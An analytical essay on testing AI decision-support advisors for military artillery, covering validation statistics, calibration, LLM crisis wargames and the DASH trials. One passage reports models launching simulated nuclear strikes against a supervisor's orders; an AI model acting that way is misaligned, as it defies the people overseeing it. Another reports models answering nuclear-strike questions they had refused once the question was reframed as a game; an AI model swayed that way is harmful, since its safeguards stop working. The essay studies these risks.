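A tester can check the fixed warning in an afternoon. She enters a few hundred positions, including some just inside and just outside the line, and compares the advisor's answers with a map. She can also test what happens when the map is out of date or the enemy jams satellite navigation. If the drone can locate a truck only to within 200 metres, the programmer can draw the line at 5.2 kilometres.

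The test shows that the software applies the rule correctly, but it can't show that five kilometres is the right distance. That remains a political judgment by whoever wrote the rule. A fixed rule also has a military disadvantage, since an enemy who learns of it can park launchers inside the strip.

Predictions are much harder to check. Suppose the advisor says that strikes like this one carry less than a 1% risk of bringing in the neighbour. A single strike that passes without trouble shows almost nothing, because that would be the usual result even if the risk were 5%. If each strike carries the same independent risk *p*, the chance of seeing no escalation in *n* strikes is

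(1 − p)^n

If *p*, the risk of escalation per strike, is 1%, the chance of seeing no escalation falls to 5% only after about 300 strikes. The tester would therefore need about 300 comparable strikes without escalation to say with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1%, and about 3,000 to say that it is below 0.1%. Few borders see that many strikes, and the strikes stop being comparable once the neighbouring country changes its government or becomes less willing to tolerate them.

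The record is also incomplete because when an officer heeds a warning and holds fire, nobody learns what the strike would have caused or whether the warning was correct. Even when the officer does fire and a neighbouring country sends troops two months later, historians may disagree about whether the strike contributed.

As with the detector, most of the advisor's alarms could be false if the event it warns of is rare. Suppose that one strike in 1,000 near the border would widen the war, and that the advisor raises an alarm for 90% of those strikes and 5% of the rest. Over 1,000 strikes, it would raise about 51 alarms, of which about one would be correct. The fixed warning would interrupt the officer even more often, because it covers every target in the strip. But instead of predicting a wider war, it refers the officer to someone who may know more, which causes a delay.

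An advisor can say somewhat more than fixed warnings do without predicting anything. For example, it could tell the officer that the shells would pass through the neighbour's radar coverage, and that the neighbour's government complained about a similar strike last week. The officer or the command post can check both statements, and a person still has to work out what they mean.

### Johnson's argument against containing AI at the tactical level

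James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, argued in 2022 that designers could not avoid the problem by leaving out strategy and building an advisor that deals only with trucks and guns. His article, *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, starts from Boyd's decision cycle, the OODA loop.

Johnson points out that orientation, the way people make sense of what they observe, is central to Boyd's cycle, although soldiers often treat the cycle as a race that the faster side wins. Orientation draws on people's culture, experience and current circumstances, and it affects both what they notice and what they decide. An officer who knows that a ceasefire begins at six o'clock will see a truck moving at half past five differently from one who doesn't. Software without that context may detect the truck accurately and still miss its significance.

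Johnson then argues that data can't make up for the missing context. Machine learning infers patterns from past cases, but wars supply few cases that are really alike, and enemies change their methods on purpose. In the extreme example, nuclear crises, there is so little data that developers would have to train systems on simulations, which can only be as good as the designers' assumptions about how an adversary behaves. People facing something new can use abductive reasoning, which means looking for the best explanation of the facts, but Johnson thinks machines can't.

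If software makes the predictions and people make the judgments, Johnson expects the line between the two to blur. People under stress tend to defer to machines, and rival states push each other to act faster. Software also influences decisions through what it shows and leaves out.

Johnson writes that tactical decisions "are not made in a vacuum and invariably have strategic effects". In a connected world even a minor dispute can grow, so an error by tactical software may cause a political crisis. He concludes that confining AI to the tactical level will do little to limit its strategic effects.

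"Invariably" claims too much, since most strikes on trucks have no political effect. The conclusion still holds if only some tactical decisions have strategic effects and nobody can reliably tell beforehand which ones will. A detector with no code about politics could still start a crisis by mistaking a neighbouring country's border patrol for an enemy unit. Leaving strategy out of the software therefore doesn't make it strategically harmless, which is a reason to include a fixed warning in even the simplest advisor.

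However, the weaker premise creates a problem for Johnson's defence of human judgment. If small events have effects that nobody can foresee, the officer can't foresee them either. A battery officer under fire may know very little about the neighbour's politics, and Krulak's fictional corporal had to radio for information. Johnson admits that human decisions in war are far from perfect and that intuition produces biases and blind spots. He claims only that people's experience, emotions and social understanding give them "a sporting chance".

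Johnson's best-known example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 disregarded an automated system that had mistaken sunlight on clouds for an incoming missile. The case shows that a person can catch such an error, but not how often people do. An army needs to know whether an officer judges better with an advisor than without one, and Johnson's article is a theoretical argument that doesn't make this comparison.

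The technology has also changed since Johnson's article, which appeared a few months before ChatGPT and mainly targets "static, pre-defined, and isolated" algorithms. A language model is less isolated, because it can be given this morning's orders and a summary of the neighbour's latest statements before it answers. It was also trained on a great deal of writing about past crises. This weakens Johnson's point about context, but his point about scarce cases holds up better, since thousands of books about the Cuban missile crisis still describe only one crisis.

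### Donovan and the theater army staff

Staff officers tried out a language model in late May 2025, when the Army War College used Donovan in a week-long classified wargame. According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the players included theater army staff officers, who work at the army headquarters for a region, in this case North America. Donovan ran on GPT-4o in the July wargame, but neither Wilcox and Metcalf nor Wilcox and Pfaff name the model it used in May.

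The organisers found that Donovan was weak at computation, spatial reasoning and long-term memory. Wilcox and Pfaff explain that when officers needed a movement time, Donovan produced a plausible answer from its data without calculating it. Because it was also weak at geography, its tables of movements were even less reliable. It also couldn't recall earlier rounds of work unless a user managed its memory. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and it can't use anything outside that window unless someone puts it back.

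All three weaknesses matter for a strike near the border. To assess whether a shell might land across the border, the advisor has to combine the gun's accuracy with the truck's distance from it. To judge how the neighbour will interpret the strike, the advisor has to remember that another battery hit something nearby on Tuesday and that the neighbour protested on Wednesday.

Software can pass arithmetic and distance calculations to an ordinary mapping program. Memory is harder to fix this way, because even if a database stores every order and protest, the advisor still has to find the relevant one. Wilcox and Metcalf accept that the technology has moved on but maintain that the problems of judgment and moral responsibility remain.

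Neither article reports error rates, so the findings show which kinds of mistake to look for but not how often they occur. Wilcox and Pfaff also report that the programme that paid for Donovan's licences could not pay the company to fix the problems the officers had found, and Donovan's performance did not improve. In December 2025 they judged generative AI "ill-suited for enhancing senior leader cognition at the strategic level" in its current form.

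### Language models in crisis games

Researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether they escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the experiment that later ones were modeled on. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had each of five models play eight countries through a simulated 14-day crisis, with 27 possible actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, but violent escalation was less common than peaceful action, and nuclear attacks were rare.

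*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues obtained similar results in 2025 from 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1. Stronger reasoning did not remove the risk, and in some simulations models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Donovan showed a milder form of the same tendency in the War College's July 2025 exercise about a Chinese cyber-attack, where its first recommendation was far more aggressive than the policy the students settled on.

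The most detailed study so far is *AI Arms and Influence* by Kenneth Payne of King's College London (Payne, 2026). In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention, and chose an action that did not have to match it. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could simply react.

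The actions came from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Each option had a value between −95 and 1,000, but the models received only its description. Border incursions had a value of 50, and a limited nuclear strike had a value of 450.

At least one side reached 450 in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games reached the level of strategic nuclear threats. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions. The mildest choice any model made was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of moves. After 268 nuclear moves, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

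Deadlines greatly changed how GPT-5.2 played. In open-ended games, it reached 450 only 17% of the time and lost every game against the other two models. In games with deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, it reached 450 every time and won six out of eight. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one setting may not be in another, and that testers should vary the time pressure. But the scenarios also varied with the deadlines, so he can't fully separate their effects.

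### How much the games show

The rules and briefings in Payne's game favoured escalation. A side gained territory by choosing a more escalatory action than its opponent, and a lead of five points won the game. One briefing said that backing down would cost the players their allies, and another said that failure to act first "means certain destruction". A model that never made concessions under these conditions was playing sensibly, and it might give a battery officer different advice if it had not been told that restraint would lead to defeat.

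Payne also included accidents, which gave any nuclear-level move a 5–15% chance of rising one to three steps on the ladder without the player's consent. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 46 such accidents and objects that Payne's totals mix them with the models' own choices. Accidents started two of the three all-out nuclear wars, after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. Payne explains this in his text, but his table lists GPT-5.2 as reaching all-out nuclear war in 14% of its games.

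The 95% figure also needs care, because Payne counts every move at 450 or above as nuclear use, including the threats at 850 and 950. A game could therefore count as nuclear use even if no weapon went off. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied the same percentage to signals and threats. According to the paper, at least one side made nuclear signals in every game, and both did in 95% of them. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes the study as more careful than most of the headlines about it.

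Payne notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models will soon replace the ones he tested. He also had no human players, so the games can't show whether people would have escalated less under the same rules. In an earlier study, from 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison and found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China.

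For an advisor at a tactical node, the models' forecasts in Payne's study matter more than the nuclear wars, because they test whether a model can predict an opponent's next move. Claude's forecasts came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66% of the time, GPT-5.2's 59% and Gemini's 51%. A 50-point margin is wide on the study's ladder, where border incursions stand at 50 and strikes deep inside the opponent's territory at 90. A model that forecast an incursion when a deep strike happened would still be within the margin, but an officer near the border would call that forecast wrong.

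About 6% of Claude's forecasts and 11% of GPT-5.2's missed by much more, falling at least 200 points below what the opponent did. The opponents were also language models, so success against them may not carry over to a foreign government.

The written reasoning was often better than the forecast that followed it. In one game, Gemini wrote that the repeated bluffs of its opponent, GPT-5.2, might be hiding preparations for a real attack, but then predicted a limited nuclear threat. GPT-5.2 instead chose a final warning before all-out attack, five steps higher on the ladder, and one of the game's accidents turned the warning into the all-out attack. This suggests that language models can usefully list ways an adversary might read a strike, including some that a tired officer would overlook, but that the officer has little reason to trust the probabilities they assign.

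### The effect of wording

The advice also depends on how people word the question. Elbaum and Panter repeated part of the 2024 experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They scored each action on a scale from −2, for steps such as peace talks, to 60, for a nuclear attack, and averaged the scores over ten simulations. They then changed the instructions or lowered the "temperature", which controls how randomly the model chooses words.

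| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The added instructions were under 50 words, in a prompt of about 1,800 words. A short summary of research on escalation helped much less, with a reduction of 8%. Nuclear attacks disappeared with the de-escalation instruction. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, since users without technical training can control the problem at no cost.

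The same result can worry a commander, because if fewer than 50 words can halve the escalation score, whoever writes the instructions has a great deal of influence over the advice. The officer at the battery may never see those instructions. Other details of the wording matter too. Elbaum and Panter cite a study by Jensen and colleagues in which seven models answered questions about 400 scenarios and were most aggressive when told to act for the United States or Britain. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

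Elbaum and Panter tested only one small model, and they acknowledge that they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A low escalation score therefore does not show that the advice was good. An advisor could get a low score by always telling the battery to hold fire, even when a patrol under attack needs artillery support.

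## Testing the advisor before commanders rely on it

Before commanders rely on an advisor, a tester has to validate it for the work they will give it. She first states which decision the advisor supports and under what conditions, then defines correct advice. She tests the software alone, then with its users, and then against deception and missing data. The results set the limits on how commanders may use the advisor, and she has to repeat at least some of the tests after each update.

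### The decision and the conditions of use

An instruction to test an artillery advisor should state what the advisor does and under what conditions. The statement might read: "The advisor recommends to a battery's duty officer which unit should answer a request for fire, or that none should yet. It covers vehicles in open farmland, in daylight, that a drone has seen within the last ten minutes. The officer has two minutes to decide." Each part of the statement affects the tests. Testers would learn little about how the officer decides in two minutes from a trial that gives her twenty, and if the statement left out "in daylight", they would have to run night trials as well.

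CSET warns that flexible systems without well-defined uses can confuse operators. The uses of language models are especially hard to define because they will answer almost any question. An officer whose advisor matches guns to requests may start asking it whether the enemy will attack tonight. The tester must either test such answers or have the developers block them. CSET also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as a shell's flight time, from predictions about people. One recommendation can contain both, and the tester should score them separately.

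The statement should also record how well the battery does now. If officers already choose a suitable unit 95% of the time, an advisor with the same success rate can only save them time. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron runs AI trials for the US Air Force, said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'* that a new capability "has got to be measured against something".

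### What counts as correct advice

Advice is harder to test than a label such as "truck", which a tester can check by looking at the object. Suppose the advisor recommends waiting to fire on a truck because there may be a family in the farmhouse. The officer waits, the truck drives away, and that evening its ammunition supplies an attack on a friendly position. The advice may still have been right, because firing might have killed the family or missed the truck. Nobody learns what would have happened if the officer had fired, which statisticians call the counterfactual.

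Field cases can make the advisor look better than it is, and collecting more of them doesn't solve this problem. If officers overrule the advisor mainly in difficult situations, those cases will tend to end badly whoever was right. Randomly choosing whether to follow the advice would allow a fair comparison, but no army would decide real strikes that way.

Testers therefore need substitutes for the missing outcome. The simplest is to check constraints, such as whether the recommended gun can reach the target. A computer can check thousands of such cases overnight, but a plan can meet every constraint and still be bad.

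In a simulator, a tester can run both choices from the same starting point and compare the simulated outcomes. However, CSET reports research showing that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, apart from those based on physics. Armed forces still use the other models because they help structure decisions and challenge assumptions.

The tester can also ask experienced officers to judge the plans, but they will disagree. One may accept a risk to the guns in order to hit the truck early, while another would save the ammunition. Their rate of agreement can also look better than it is. If two judges each approve 80% of plans at random, they will agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

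κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the judges actually agree on 80% of plans, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so the judges' standards are much less alike than "80% agreement" suggests.

The tester can set clear, separate criteria for whether a plan is feasible, lawful and consistent with the commander's intent, and she should settle their wording before anyone sees a plan. The judges should not know which plans came from software. She has to put all the plans into the same format first, since a judge would easily recognise a machine's tidy table next to an officer's notes.

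### Testing the software alone

The tester now runs the software on cases that its developers have not seen. Suppose a failure means recommending a unit that cannot carry out the task, and the advisor completes 300 trials without a failure. The tester can then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%, using the same arithmetic as for the strikes near the border. At a 1% failure rate, a battery that asked for 40 recommendations a day would receive a bad one every two or three days on average.

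If the advisor completes *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, so a tester needs about 300 trials to claim a rate below 1%. If it fails once, the tester needs about 475.

This arithmetic requires the trials to be independent and representative. Three hundred pictures of one truck from one flight amount to little more than a single case. If the tester picks only clear summer days, the result doesn't apply to fog. Spreading the 300 trials evenly over six kinds of terrain leaves only 50 for each, and even with no failures in those 50, the failure rate in that terrain could be almost 6%.

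### Calibration of stated confidence

An advisor that shows a confidence figure needs a further test. The figure is calibrated if it matches how often the advisor is right, so that about 80% of the answers marked "80%" turn out to be correct. The tester groups the answers by stated confidence and counts the correct ones in each group. An invented test of 1,000 vehicle identifications might give these results:

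| Confidence shown | Identifications | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 118 | 59% |
| 80% | 300 | 237 | 79% |
| 95% | 500 | 410 | 82% |

The two lower figures are nearly right, but identifications marked 95% are correct only a little more than 80% of the time. An officer who acted only on these would expect to be wrong once in 20 times but would be wrong almost once in five.

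Testers often summarise such a table with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here the gaps are 1, 1 and 13 percentage points, and the weighted average is 7 points. The average does not show that nearly all of the error is in the group that officers are most likely to act on, so testers should report the whole table.

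An advisor can be well calibrated without being useful. If half the objects in an area are military, an advisor that shows "50%" for every object is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the crew tell which ones are military. The Brier score accounts for both calibration and how well the advisor separates military objects from the rest. It is the average of (p − o)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the object is military and 0 if it isn't, so lower scores are better. The advisor that always shows 50% scores 0.25, while one that shows either 90% or 10% and is right nine times out of ten scores 0.09.

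Developers can often correct poor calibration by relabelling the figures, for example by showing 82% wherever the software now shows 95%. The correction lasts only while conditions stay similar. If military vehicles become rarer, the base rate changes and the new figures will be wrong too.

Calibration also requires an observable outcome. Nobody can calibrate "90% confident that this is the best plan", because nobody sees how the other plans would have turned out. The advisor can instead give probabilities for parts of the plan, such as the chance that the mortar section will be ready within three minutes, and the tester can time the section with a stopwatch.

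### Testing the advisor with its users

Officers can still make bad decisions with good software if they misread the screen, ignore sound advice or accept unsound advice. The tester therefore needs to compare three results: the crew's decisions without the advisor, the advisor's recommendations without the crew, and the crew's decisions with the advisor. For the battery, the important comparison is between the crew's decisions with and without the advisor.

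If every crew works without the advisor first, its second run will benefit from practice as well as from the advisor. The usual remedy is a crossover design, in which half the crews start with the advisor and half without it, and then they swap. The tester also alternates the scenarios so that the easier one isn't always paired with the advisor.

### The first two DASH trials

The US Air Force has published results from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of trials that compare planning software with military staff. The Air Force held three in 2025, each at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Teams of programmers, most of them from companies, built tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a control post. The battle managers then tried the tools in simulated fighting.

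| Trial | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Decide what actions are possible against an object | Seven times faster with AI | Machine errors "on par" with human errors |
| DASH-2 | Match weapons and platforms to targets | Under ten seconds for recommendations | Accuracy "on par" with human performance |
| DASH-3 | Generate whole courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | 97% valid for the best machine solutions, 48% for people |

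Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reports that in DASH-1, a US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. The staff made decisions seven times faster and found three times as many valid solutions in the second run, but some of both gains may have come from practice.

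In July 2025, the DASH-2 experiment tested the kind of matching an advisor would do for a gun battery. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems within an hour.

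That is about 300 solutions for each problem, which would take a person two and a half hours to check at 30 seconds each. The 6,000 solutions are much weaker evidence than 6,000 independent trials. A tool that ignores the weather in one solution will probably ignore it in most of its solutions to the same problem, so the useful sample size is closer to 20. Even a perfect score on 20 independent problems would be consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14%.

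The reported figures don't fit together easily. Major General Robert Claude, who works on the Air Force's battle management programme, told reporters that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten courses of action and that people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates from this that the software was 400 times faster per plan. It was 120 times faster per set of plans. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* quotes a sixteenfold gain from Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme. The software's ten plans were also only about three times as many as people's three, not 30 times as many. The officers may have been describing different parts of the trial, but a reader would need the raw counts to reconcile the figures.

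The Department of War reports that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This is a prediction about problems the team had already seen, and the change might help less on new ones. The companies' programmers also often sat next to the battle managers during the practice runs and used their advice to improve the tools. This is a good way to build software, but the final evaluation should then use problems and people that are new to the programmers.

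### DASH-3 and the 97% figure

In the autumn of 2025, teams from six companies and one from the Air Force built tools that generated whole courses of action. US, Canadian and British personnel took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, that the best machine solutions were 97% viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

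Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* attributes the evaluation of the plans to the Air Force, which also ran the trial. Neither Breaking Defense nor Henley reports who the individual judges were, whether they knew which plans came from software, or how often they disagreed. Neither defines "tactically valid." A valid plan can still be worse than another, so a tool that proposed only safe, unambitious options might score well.

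The number of plans is also missing. A rounded 97% could mean 28 valid plans out of 29, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to almost 100%, or 970 out of 1,000, with an interval of about 96% to 98%. Both intervals assume that the plans are independent, but several plans for the same problem are not.

The comparison is also between the best machine solutions and human performance in general. Suppose that seven tools each submit 30 plans and all produce valid plans 80% of the time. The best score among the seven will average about 89%, purely by luck. Luck of this size could widen the gap between 97% and 48%, but it could not explain all of it. In a fairer trial, testers would pick the best tool on one set of problems, score it on another, and publish the results for all seven. They could also report how the best human team did.

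Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. He had deliberately taken the human participants outside their normal training and put them under pressure. They had an hour to work on problems involving land, sea, space and electronic warfare, although most of their experience was in air operations. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified approximations of the data they normally used.

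Both people and software received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and the people often forgot details under pressure. The company behind the 97% tool had standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and converted the written passages into a form its software could use. The 97% therefore reflects both the tool and this preparation. A battery that receives new orders at night may have nobody to do the same work.

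The trial suggests that software can turn a well-prepared briefing into acceptable plans much faster than a staff facing unfamiliar problems. It is much weaker evidence of how the tool would compare with an experienced crew doing its usual job, or of whether a crew makes better final decisions with it. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist, said in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that the tools were "not perfect" but that participants would love to have them tomorrow. Their enthusiasm is evidence that the tools were pleasant to use, but not that the plans would have worked.

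### "No hallucinations" and subtle errors

Ohlund also reported that his team observed no hallucinations (invented content, such as a squadron that doesn't exist) in DASH-3. Most errors in DASH-2 were of another kind. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude said the software might, for example, propose an infrared-guided weapon without taking account of cloudy weather. Such a plan could fail even if it contained nothing invented.

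A trial can therefore produce many subtle errors even if it produces no hallucinations. An officer might notice an imaginary squadron at once, but catching the infrared error takes someone who knows the weapon and has seen the forecast. Battle managers also told DefenseScoop that the DASH-2 tools sometimes produced inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message.

DASH-3 doesn't show that developers have fixed the weather problem. Henley explains that the simulation could not fully represent weather, so the organisers introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Finney described weather to SIGNAL Media as something for the crew to discuss and work around. If a tool still failed to account for clouds, DASH-3 might not have revealed it.

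The briefing documents may have reduced hallucinations too, because they gave the software a fixed, checked set of facts. In the field, an advisor would also receive chat messages, old reports and rumours. The Air Force would have to publish how many outputs its team checked, and how closely, for readers to judge the claim of "no hallucinations".

The trials of 2026 have added little on accuracy so far. In May the Air Force combined tools for all three tasks in a larger experiment called MASH. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* reports that participants acted as both users and expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. One captain said that his team had needed up to an hour for a single task a week earlier and could now do five or six in that time, but the team had also had a week's practice. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space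 Force combine multiple AI tools*, that data analysis was still under way and that early results showed faster decisions. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports that a later DASH gave participants real-time measurements of each run, but it does not give a rate of valid plans.

### Deception and missing data

An enemy who knows about the advisor will try to mislead it with decoys, camouflage, false radio traffic or planted messages. The sample-size arithmetic does not hold here, because it assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases. If a detector rejects 98 of 100 different decoy designs, an enemy who discovers the two that fooled it will build hundreds of them, and the detector may then fail nearly every time.

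Deception tests need an opposing team that can look for weaknesses, change its methods and try again. The tester should give the team a realistic budget and record how long it takes to fool the advisor and how much the trick costs. If the team fools the advisor with painted plywood in an afternoon, the advisor needs another sensor or a narrower use. If the team needs three weeks and a copy of the software, commanders may accept the risk but should guard the software carefully.

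The tester can examine missing data more systematically by removing one source at a time and then several together. Five sources, each present or absent, give 32 combinations. To show a failure rate below about 1% in every combination, she would need some 9,600 trials without a failure, so she will concentrate on the likely losses, such as the radar link, and the dangerous ones, such as the no-strike list. She should also delay some messages and change their order, because a bad link can do both.

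For each data source the advisor loses, the tester checks whether it clearly shows the officer what is missing and that its confidence is lower. An advisor that gives fewer answers after losing its radar may be working properly. If the tester scores only the number of answers, she will reward the version that guesses when data is missing.

Realistic tests also require suitable ranges. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, has reported gaps in the ability to test long-range, networked kill chains on open-air ranges. A simulation can include hundreds of sensors and launchers, but it will omit some of the faults that appear when real radios, vehicles and tired people work together.

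### Limits of use and retesting

The test results should lead to written limits that an officer can apply without reading the test report. For the battery, these might allow the advisor to recommend units against vehicles in open farmland by day if the drone report is less than ten minutes old and the no-strike list is current. They might forbid its use in towns, where the tester ran too few trials, or for predicting enemy plans, which she didn't test. The software should enforce as many of these limits as it can, for instance by blocking target rankings when the no-strike list is out of date.

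CSET recommends that commanders authorise a decision-support system for a particular time, place and context, and prepare their forces to change its settings as conditions and the acceptable risk change. It also wants operators involved in lethal operations to pass an examination before using one. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the Air Force's battle management programmes, argued for starting with narrow uses, where people still have a good idea of what the answer should look like and can check the software's work. An advisor limited to such uses will be least helpful with the complicated problems on which officers most want help.

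An update can make an advisor more accurate on average but less accurate in the conditions a particular unit faces. Suppose that 80% of the test cases are in daylight and 20% are at night. Before the update, the advisor is right 91% of the time by day and 86% at night, or 90% overall. Afterwards, it is right 98% of the time by day and 73% at night. Its overall accuracy has risen to 93%, but it is now much worse for a battery that fights mostly at night.

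The tester should therefore repeat the old tests after each update, compare the results for each condition, and add new cases that the developers haven't seen. A new language model counts as an update, and so does a change to the model's instructions, since a few dozen words could halve the escalation score in Elbaum and Panter's experiment. New maps and sensors can also change the advice.

Combining tools from different companies, as the Air Force did in MASH, multiplies the testing needed. If a headquarters can choose among four tools for each of three tasks, there are 64 possible combinations, and testing the 12 tools separately will miss some faults that appear when one tool passes data to another. A computer can repeat the software tests overnight, but trials with users take people away from other duties. A tester might rerun the user trials only when an update changes the screen or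 a noticeable share of the recommendations.

CSET also calls for regular certification of the units that use such systems, and for each unit to have an officer who records flaws and mistakes. Testers can draw realistic cases from those records for the next round of testing. If a battery reports that the advisor confused a water tanker with a fuel truck, testers should add that pair to the test set before the next version arrives.

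### The Pentagon's capacity to test

All this work requires people who can say that a test was too easy. The US armed services have their own test organisations, and the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the design of their tests of major weapons. William LaPlante, a former head of Pentagon acquisition, explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* that the office is valuable because the people who built or managed a system may not tell a commander whether they tested it properly.

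Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a large cut to the office. According to The Washington Times (2025), he wrote that a review had found "redundant, nonessential, nonstatutory functions" there, and that these slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that he expected to save $300 million a year and ended contractor support within seven days.

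The size of the cut depends on whether one counts authorised posts or actual staff. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, about three quarters. But The Washington Times reported that only 94 people worked there at the time, 82 of them civilians. The order allowed 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half the actual staff. Military Times reported a partial recovery to 45 positions by September 2025.

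GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit for the US Congress, examined the effects between January and June 2026. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". GAO did not trace a particular failure in the field to the cuts.

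In a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) released in August, critical members of the Senate and House Armed Services Committees cited further details from the audit. The test office now oversaw 173 programmes, down from 265. GAO's covering letter mentions "different factors" behind that reduction, so the loss of staff may not explain all of it. For about two months, staff also lacked access to the central test data, which a contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, managed.

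An AI advisor might never come under the office's oversight. The armed services can develop prototypes quickly through the middle tier of acquisition. According to the letter, only 15 of roughly 110 such projects were on the office's oversight list in February 2026. GAO reported concerns that the services might be using this and other rapid routes to avoid operational testing, and suggested that Congress consider whether to require oversight explicitly. Without that oversight, a battery's advisor could arrive with test results only from its developer and the service that bought it.

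Outsiders have also lost some ways of checking. DOT&E published its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) in March, but Senator Warren's office reports that by 31 July all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. The committee members asked Hegseth to restore them.

More testers would still need a common way to report their findings. Kuntz (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence And War*, found no indication that the Pentagon had department-wide measures of how accurate its algorithms are. Some individual programmes have excellent measures, but a commander who has to combine one programme's detector with another's matching software can't easily use those measures to predict how the two will perform together. Kuntz considers the Pentagon's general principles, such as requiring AI to be "responsible" and "reliable", far too vague for that purpose.

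She proposes a competition in which selected regional commanders of US forces and the Pentagon's central AI office would each develop tools for measuring and predicting accuracy. After a few years, the defense secretary would choose the most useful ones for the whole department. This would take time, and giving each algorithm a single accuracy score would be misleading, since a detector's alerts can be mostly right in one district and mostly wrong in the next. A common reporting format would be more useful. It could require every programme to state its test conditions, the number of independent cases, who judged the results and how well the stated confidence matched them. The Air Force could add most of this to its published account of DASH-3 without running another trial.

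## Getting commanders to trust the advisor as far as it deserves

Test results do little good if officers ignore the advisor where it works or follow it where it doesn't. Researchers use "trust" to mean different things. Some ask people whether they trust a system or support its adoption, while others watch whether people change an answer because of it. An officer might say she trusts the advisor and recommend that her brigade buy it, but still ignore its warning that what looks like a rocket launcher on her screen is a grain lorry. The advice affects what happens to the lorry only if she changes her answer, and the change helps only if the advice is right.

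The aim is therefore calibrated trust, and more trust can do harm. Take again the advisor that is right 95% of the time in open desert but only 60% in towns. Suppose half of a battery's objects are in each, and the duty officer alone is right 80% of the time in both. If she always follows the advisor, she will be right 77.5% of the time, which is worse than working alone. If she follows it only in the desert, she will be right 87.5% of the time.

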